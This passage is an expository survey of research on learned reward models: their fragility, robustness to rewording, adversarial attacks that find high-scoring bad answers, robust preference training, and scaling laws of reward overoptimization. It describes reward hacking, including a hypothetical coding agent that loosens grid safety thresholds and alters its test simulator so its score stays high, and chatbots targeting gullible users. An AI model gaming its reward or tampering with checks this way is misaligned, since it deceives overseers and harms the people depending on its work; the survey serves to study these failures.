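The usual way of learning rewards for robots at that time could hide such errors. An agent practises a task, labellers compare clips of what it does, and the developers refit the reward model and train the agent further, repeating this cycle many times. The reward model only has to be accurate for behaviour close to the agent's current behaviour, and the next comparisons can correct errors there.

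McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the final learned reward was enough to train a new agent to do the task. They froze the reward and trained the new agent from a random start. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each one.

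As the original agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the original agent had become too good to supply useful data. At 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from clumsy movement to good running. At 8 million steps, most showed good running, so the reward model had few comparisons from which to learn how to grade a beginner's clumsy movements.

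In a simpler world of two rooms, the agent earned its reward by staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward networks had little data from it, and some gave parts of it spuriously high scores. New agents trained on single networks often did much worse than the originals, some with returns near zero. Averaging five networks, which a later section covers, removed these failures. The length of the original agent's training made no clear difference in this world. McKinney and colleagues warn that results from such small environments may not carry over to larger ones.

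Language model developers face a similar situation when they reuse a reward model to train a new policy, as in the RewardBench 2 experiments with policies built on a different base model.

### Rewording the same answers

If someone rewords two answers without changing what they mean, people should still prefer the same one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same holds for ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It altered the answer pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in 28 ways. Some alterations only added spaces around punctuation marks, while others added typing errors, paraphrased the text or shortened the variable names in a program. The study then measured how often the better answer still got the higher score. It compared rankings because an alteration such as wrapping text in quotation marks might justify a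 lower score, but should lower both answers' scores about equally.

Accuracy fell substantially for both large and small models, in many cases below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. A developer who picked a model by its original test score could therefore have picked the wrong one for messier text.

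In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution gives its final answer in a box and every wrong one gives it under an "Answer" heading, so the format is a spurious cue to correctness. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A model that relied only on the format would have scored almost zero, so this one must have used the content as well. But part of its original accuracy came from the format, and a held-out test with the same formatting could not have shown this.

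Some alterations are harsher than what a model would meet in ordinary use, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a wrong one. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues designed all the alterations by hand without targeting any particular model, and they expect a targeted search to do more damage. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

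### Scoring paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the fault during training. Their labellers had given each answer $y$ a rating $s$. They had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every answer, and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term rewards a score close to the rating, and the second, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. If an answer scores 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.5, the second term adds 2.5 to the loss, about as much as the first term adds when a score is 1.6 away from the rating.

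The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and then on the reworded ones.

| Kind of question | Standard training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On difficult chat, rewording lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and the repaired model's by 8.7. More than half of that difference came from the repaired model's accuracy on the original pairs, which was 4.2 points lower than the standard model's. Its accuracy on the reworded pairs was only 3.6 points higher. On safety questions, the repaired model was less accurate on both original and reworded pairs. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data contained no explicit safety examples, but it also contained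 no code or mathematics, and accuracy on reworded pairs rose in those areas.

Paraphrases were the only alterations in the model's training, but it also became more robust to very different ones. In code and mathematics, the loss of accuracy from these other alterations fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. Adding the paraphrases to the data as extra answers with the same ratings helped less in all four categories.

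A language model compared the repaired reward model's answers with those from the standard reward model, both for best-of-N with 64 draws and for a policy trained on the answers chosen this way. The repaired model's answers won up to 59 per cent of the time. This result calls for some caution because the same language model had written the paraphrases, although controlling for length did not change the outcome.

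### Searching for bad answers that score highly

Paraphrases change the wording of ordinary answers, but a policy trained against a reward model may go much further and produce text that no labeller would have thought to test. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a separate policy to find such text in advance.

The method needs two reward models, $r_1$, which is the target, and $r_2$, which serves as a check. The attacking policy receives the reward

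$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same question, and the constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and $\lambda$ is 10. An answer that scores 3 on the target and 1 on the check gets a reward of −7, because both models rate it as good. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the check gets 21. The large $\lambda$ steers the search towards answers that the check rates as bad, and away from answers that both models rate as good but score differently.

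The researchers attacked three reward models that had ranked near the top of RewardBench. Human annotators judged 50 pairs of answers for each model, without knowing which method had produced which answer. They agreed that the attacking answer was worse in 100 per cent of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and 79 per cent for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question. The smaller Nvidia model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another, so a fixed list of bad answers would be a poor test for new models.

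To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than usual. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average and label the ordinary answer as the winner. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it in the same way. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

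Nobody has to label the new pairs, which saves money but assumes that the attacks are bad answers. The human verdicts above suggest that this assumption is mostly right, with some ties or errors. An unusual but excellent answer that only the target model scored highly would be recorded in the data as the worse answer.

In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Their best result was only slightly better, at least when another reward model supplied the true scores, so the repair mainly helps developers who stop training late. The repaired model was much harder to exploit, although its overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent.

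The procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Each round takes as much computing as an entire ordinary run because it trains another policy and another reward model. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another. The search also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. If both learned from labellers who like flattery, flattering answers will score well on both, so the attacking policy will not be rewarded for producing them.

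### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Another approach is to update the reward model while the policy trains. The most direct way is to pause training at intervals, ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, and refit the reward model, but this takes time and money.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that needs less computation. A language model represents a text internally as lists of numbers called hidden states, which change as training changes the policy. R2M feeds the policy's latest hidden states into the last stage of the reward model, along with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After each step of policy training, R2M takes several answers to a question and treats the highest-scoring one as the winner of a new comparison and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. It then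 updates only the last stage, using the Bradley–Terry loss and an extra term that widens the gaps between scores. This adds little to training time and memory use.

Huang and colleagues tried R2M with two language models on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality. The trained policies won 26.0 and 30.2 per cent of comparisons with a fixed reward model, and 31.2 and 38.2 per cent with R2M. Training the fixed reward model further on labelled pairs before policy training raised the win rates only to 27.4 and 32.2 per cent. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating the last stage without them helped little, and replacing them with random noise made the policy worse than with the fixed reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 and 78.6 per cent.

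However, the update pairs contain no new human judgement. If the reward model gives a flattering answer the top score and an honest one the bottom score, the update will treat the flattering answer as the better one and widen the gap between their scores. The rise in accuracy suggests that such errors did not dominate in these experiments. But the held-out preferences came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training questions, so the accuracy measurements do not test the method on new topics or new people. R2M's policies also moved further from the reference policy than ordinary ones did, which would be risky if the updated scores were wrong.

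### Training for the worst nearby data

Distributionally robust training prepares for a shift without seeing it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data distribution $P$. The robust version considers every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of $P$, called the radius, and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_r \;\max_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le \rho} \;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(r)\big].$$

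Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on 90 per cent of the data and 1.5 on the other 10 per cent, so its average loss is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.33$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Within a distance of 0.1, the worst case moves 10 per cent of the probability from the easy examples to the hard ones, which raises the average loss to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.46$.

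A second model, with losses of 0.3 and 0.9, has a higher average loss of 0.36 but a lower worst-case loss of $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. Ordinary training would choose the first model, while robust training would choose the second, which is a little worse on common cases but much better on rare ones.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses this distance in an algorithm that differs little from ordinary training. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples, finds the worst weights the radius allows and updates the model with those weights. In a batch of ten with one hard example and a radius of 0.1, it moves all the weight of one easy example to the hard one, whose weight doubles.

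### What each version lets vary

Mandal and colleagues mainly want to protect against poor performance on new questions, but when they fit the reward model, they reweight whole examples, each made up of a question, both answers and the label. They reweight questions alone only when they train the policy, giving more weight to those where the current policy's score, minus the KL penalty, is low. However, a low score does not necessarily mean a poor answer, because scores for different questions have no common scale.

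One study trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on Unified-Feedback and tested them on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. The study reports that robust training improved the reward models' average accuracy, with marked gains on some tasks such as reasoning, and that it also improved the policies. The new datasets differ from the training data in several respects at once, so the results do not show which kind of shift the method handles best.

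*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also lets the whole example vary, but it mainly addresses changes in users' preferences. One of its two algorithms, KLDPO, measures distance by KL divergence and weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. In the example above, the hard tenth of the data would get 29 per cent of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 60 per cent at $\tau = 0.5$. The other algorithm, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how many examples have to move and how far. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty for losses that change quickly when an example changes slightly.

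In the clearest test, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small model, on preferences that combined two emotions in the text, with a weight of 0.9 on fear and 0.1 on anger. They then evaluated the model with increasing weight on anger. Ordinary direct preference optimisation did best near the original mixture and got much worse as the weights moved away from it, while both robust algorithms stayed stable. In another test, they trained on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity, and the robust versions did better on all five evaluation measures, three of which were not used in training.

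Their results on general benchmarks are more mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks measure skill, not the preferences of a new group of users, so they are weak evidence about robustness to changed preferences.

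Kim and colleagues object to letting the whole example vary, because the worst case may then put weight on questions and answers that hardly ever occur. They argue that developers control how they collect questions and answers, and that more data reduces the uncertainty about them, whereas disagreement and inconsistency among people persist. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets only the preference labels vary. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers one answer, the worst case replaces $q$ with

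$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

with a limit at 0 or 1. The sign is whichever contradicts the current policy. Because the formula is exact, the method adds almost no computing.

With $\rho = 0.04$, a policy that favours an answer with 90 per cent support has to treat that support as 84 per cent, and the best score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.66. When support is between about 40 and 60 per cent, the worst case can reverse the majority, so the best gap is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from narrow majorities. This is reasonable if those majorities are mostly noise, but it loses information if they are real.

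If each pair has a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation. Developers can avoid this by replacing 1 with a number such as 0.95, but every pair then gets the same margin, whether or not people would agree about it. The method is most useful when each pair has several votes, or when the judge is a language model that outputs a confidence score.

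Kim and colleagues test DPO-PRO with 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. A reward model supplies the true preferences, and the researchers flip them at a rate not given to the algorithm. They report that DPO-PRO handles this noise better than earlier versions of direct preference optimisation, and they also apply it to a public health task. However, random flips do not closely resemble the preferences of a new group of users with different tastes.

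DPO-PRO also handles flipped labels differently from the corrected loss described earlier. In the example with 20 per cent flips, the corrected loss restores the gap from 1.05 to 2.20, while DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.04$ shrinks it further, to 0.63. The smaller gap makes the policy less confident, and so less likely to act strongly on a wrong label, but it does not recover what people wanted.

### Choosing the radius

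Developers cannot tell from data collected before a shift how large the shift will be, but if they expect a certain change, they can calculate a radius from it. In the worked example, if hard cases might grow from 10 to 20 per cent of use, a total variation radius of 0.1 is enough. If they might reach 40 per cent, the radius has to be 0.3, and the worst-case loss for the first model rises from 0.46 to 0.72.

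Developers can also simulate a shift by leaving a group, such as one language or country, out of the training data. They can then train with several radii and see which works best on the omitted group. This is more informative than an ordinary held-out test, though the best radius for one omitted group may not be best for another.

The approximation behind WDPO holds for a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, so quadrupling the data would halve the radius. This rule from statistical theory makes sense as protection against an unlucky sample, because luck matters less in a larger sample. It does not address the difference between labellers in one country and users in another, which stays the same however many labellers take part.

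Too large a radius makes the model worse if no shift occurs. The second model in the worked example has an average loss of 0.36 instead of 0.33, and it is the better choice only if the radius exceeds about 0.04. At a radius of 0.9, training uses only the hard tenth of the examples, which may be hard because their labels are wrong. If 90 of 100 labels favour one answer and the other ten are mistakes, a radius of 0.1 doubles the weight of the mistakes and cuts the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.39, moving it further from the true gap.

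Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust estimates shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary direct preference optimisation. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the method, since Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve it.

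No radius protects against a kind of case that the developers did not foresee. In the worked example, if a new kind of question makes up 5 per cent of use and has a loss of 5, the average loss rises to $0.95 \times 0.33 + 0.05 \times 5$, or about 0.56. The total variation distance is only 0.05, inside the radius of 0.1, yet the loss is higher than the calculated worst case of 0.46. The algorithm found that figure by reweighting recorded examples, so it could not give any weight to a kind of question that nobody had recorded.

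A larger radius does not help with this. If every training clip of the feeding robot ends with the spoon in front of the mouth, the rules "closer to the mouth" and "further back" agree on the score of every clip. They therefore have the same loss on every example and under every reweighting. A few comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would separate the two rules, but someone would have to think of collecting them.

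## How far a preference model can safely be optimised

Developers cannot foresee every kind of case, but they can limit how far training moves a policy from behaviour they have already observed. They can draw fewer answers in best-of-N, raise the penalty weight $\beta$, stop training early, or cap the KL divergence from the reference policy at a budget $K$. These measures reduce how strongly the policy can favour answers that the preference model overrates, but they do not correct the wrong scores.

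KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Beyond the first few draws, doubling $N$ adds only about 0.7 nats.

### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this divergence grows. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' gold scores rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

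With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ for the gain in gold score over the reference policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gain rises at first and $b$ how fast the model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 after 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and vanish at 25 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

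Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so policies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

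Adding a KL penalty left the gold score at any given divergence about the same, but raised the score from the small reward model. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds generally, $\beta$ determines where a policy ends up on the curve of gold score against divergence, but does not raise the curve.

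Fresh comparisons might raise the limit on safe optimisation. Suppose developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and refit the reward model on new comparisons before each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $(d/k)\big(a - b\ln(d/k)\big)$, and the total gain exceeds that of a single round of distance $d$ by $b\,d\ln k$. The paper derives this result from the fitted curve and leaves testing it to future work.

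All these curves measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, which serves as the gold judge. If the gold judge is itself biased, the true peak for human users could come much earlier. Gao and colleagues also doubt that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models of three sizes, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. As the divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then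 fell. With a small $\beta$, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. Win rates still rose and then fell after correcting for the length of summaries. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which depends only on the recorded answers. Many policies therefore fit the comparisons equally well, including some that shift probability to texts nobody compared.

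### What a divergence budget restricts

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. The size of a change to a policy does not determine how much it affects quality.

In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was harmful. Best-of-N multiplies any answer's probability by at most $N$, so nine draws return the harmful answer at most 0.9 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 1.31 nats. A trained policy with the same divergence could give that answer a probability of about 27 per cent by taking a little probability from all the others. Which outcome occurs at this divergence depends only on the scores and the training method.

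Developers also usually average the divergence over prompts, so a policy can stay within the limit while diverging sharply on a few of them. Even a small average of 0.02 nats allows 1 nat for each user if the divergence is confined to 2 per cent of users, which is enough to raise their rate of agreement from 20 to about 86 per cent. The chatbots that learned to single out gullible users in simulations would be well within such a limit. A separate limit for each prompt would solve this problem, but not the first one.

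### How much improvement the data can support

The right amount of optimisation ought to depend on how much the developers know about people's preferences. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one.

They start from a simplified world with a very large number of possible answers. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (which here has nothing to do with the logistic function). Any given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. People compare $M$ pairs of answers, which they choose without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are worth $\mu$ on average. A policy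 that has seen the comparisons and has an average divergence of at most $K$ can then improve on the reference policy by no more than

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality: for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the reference policy $R$ is normal, so the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives

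$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data half, the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Of the compared answers, at most $2pM$ are relevant to a typical prompt, so even a policy with access to their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of about that many normal draws. The expected maximum of $m$ such draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Allowing for the random number of relevant answers, and for the option of choosing none of them, changes the logarithm to $\ln(1+2pM)$.

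With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the data limit is $\sqrt{2\ln 6001}$, or about 4.17. Doubling the number of comparisons doubles the labelling cost but raises the limit by only 4 per cent, to 4.33. This holds whether the labels are perfect or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The two limits meet at $K = \ln 6001$, or 8.7 nats. Beyond that point, a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling, because the amount of data limits it. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let $K$ grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more, which in best-of-N means twice as many draws.

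This advice is incomplete as a safety rule. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, although a tenfold error in estimating it shifts the recommended budget by only 2.3 nats. The gap between what the theorem permits and what the paper shows to be achievable is larger than that. Aouad and colleagues prove that gains of this order are possible by using the comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers completely. In the example that is 774 answers, of which only about eight are relevant to a given prompt, so the useful budget is $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, or 2.0 nats. For best-of-N, the theory leaves open whether to stop at 20 draws or at 16,000.

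The theorem also does not imply that true reward will fall. In the simplified world, a policy that makes the best use of the comparisons eventually stops improving as the budget grows, but it never gets worse. Actual declines come from scores that are wrong in the ways earlier sections describe, and the formula has no term for these errors.

The experiments resemble Gao's but use newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold judge, and the researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using both best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and the exponential tilt, and recorded the highest gold score it could reach. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks,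 compared with 80 per cent for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57 per cent for a line in $M$. When the gold judge's labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ line still explained about 95 to 96 per cent.

It seems well supported that preference data have steeply diminishing returns, at least with a machine as the judge. The square root is less certain, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ are almost proportional over this range of $M$. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted about as well (99.0 per cent), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger models, the square root fitted better when labels were perfect.

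It is also somewhat unclear why the formula works, because the experiments break its assumptions. Each training answer appeared in only one comparison. Under the formula's assumptions, that would show only that the winner beat one rival, which makes it worth $0.56\sigma$ more than average, and no amount of such data could raise the gain further. The test answers were also all new, and under the same assumptions new answers offer no gain. The reward models must have improved by generalising from one answer to similar ones, which the theory rules out, so the formula may describe these systems well without explaining them.

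Finally, the fits describe the height of the peak, but a developer deciding how far to optimise needs to know its location. The researchers used the gold judge to find each peak. Developers without such a judge would have to find it more slowly, by asking people to compare samples from the policy at increasing divergence and stopping when people no longer prefer the newer samples.

### When a few errors are enormous

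The first half of the proof above limits the gain in true reward but not the gain in the preference model's score, which can behave very differently if its errors on a few answers are enormous.

Suppose a courier firm scores its drivers by the number of parcels they deliver, and a rare scanner fault records a billion parcels at once. A driver who sets off the fault on one day in a million raises her average by 1,000 parcels a day. She works as before on every other day, so a supervisor who limits how much her behaviour may change will hardly notice.

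Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this idea into a theorem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any divergence budget, however small, some policy meets both. When the extreme scores are errors and true value is light-tailed, such a policy is worth practically no more than the reference policy. (The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.)

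The construction raises the probability of answers that score above $t$ to about $1/t$. If their original probability was $1/t^3$, this adds about 1.5 to the average score whatever $t$ is, but the divergence falls from 0.013 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ to 0.00003 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If their original probability was $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the average score rises by about 1, but the divergence is nearly 1 nat at $t = 1{,}000$ and doesn't shrink as $t$ increases further.

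Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The result depends on independence as much as on light tails. In an example adapted from theirs, true value has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 of the average, and the model scores all other answers exactly. The errors are normal with mean zero at every level of quality, but their spread depends on true value. A very high score is therefore far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from a superb one, and even the strongest selection for high scores raises average true value to only about 1.

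To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

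This is reassuring about those two models, though both are now old. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the budget, and ordinary training may never find them. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the scores, but where huge values are real, a cap hides the differences between them. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one.

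If both reward models have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to be bad in other respects. They infer that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training has succeeded so far.

Tails matter for harm as well as for scores, because a divergence limit protects less well against rare disasters than against ordinary losses. If true value is normal under the reference policy, the divergence half of the earlier proof also works with the sign of $t$ reversed, so average true value cannot fall by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A limit of 0.01 nats then keeps the loss to at most $0.14\sigma$, with no assumption about the preference model. But if one answer in a million does a million units of damage, the same 0.01 nats could raise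 that answer's probability to 0.16 per cent and the expected damage from 1 unit to about 1,600.

### A fixed objective and a very capable system

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that disasters become the normal result when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, whatever the means. The argument covers reward models trained on human comparisons.

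One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A clumsy agent could do little harm, since operators would reject its code. A very capable agent could loosen the thresholds to reduce the number of power cuts and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would keep its score excellent until the grid failed.

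The formal argument defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the highest average value a policy could achieve without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the average value when a system with full knowledge of the world maximises an objective unrelated to human wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be far lower than $V_0$, because such a system would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends. They choose a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines and call any average value below it catastrophic.

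Their main theorem gives the least information about people's true preferences, in bits, that an objective must contain if a perfect optimiser is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right].$$

True values lie between −1 and 1. The term $\varepsilon$ is $\bar V$ plus half the standard deviation of the value that an unrelated objective produces. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. The attainability of the most attainable outcome sets the multiplier in front of the bracket.

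A simple case shows where the multiplier comes from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible, and the designers write the objective before anyone knows which. To be safe, the objective must rank a good outcome highest in every group. Each group requires its own information, because in this model knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another.

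If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. Each comparison label supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would fall short by a factor of more than 13,000.

The result is different when the system's capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that starts from the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for leaving them. They prove what they call Goldilocks' law: for any amount of information, however small, some objective optimised at some strength beats $V_0$. For a very weak optimiser, the change in average true value is proportional to the covariance between the objective and true value among the starting policies. The proof uses an objective that combines a faint copy of people's true preferences with independent noise. This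 makes the covariance positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation raises average true value.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable objective exists, which may not be the one a company has trained. If flattery or another spurious feature makes the reward run counter to true value, the covariance can be negative, and then even very slight optimisation does harm. The theorem also does not specify how much optimisation is right or how large the benefit will be, and the benefit could be too small to notice.

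Some assumptions behind the catastrophe theorem are doubtful, especially that the values of different outcomes are independent. People who dislike one blackout dislike others, and a reward model built on a language model starts with a good deal of information about such patterns, which counts towards the required bits. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold 128 billion bits. Only a fraction of these can concern human preferences, but it is not obvious that 4 billion is out of reach.

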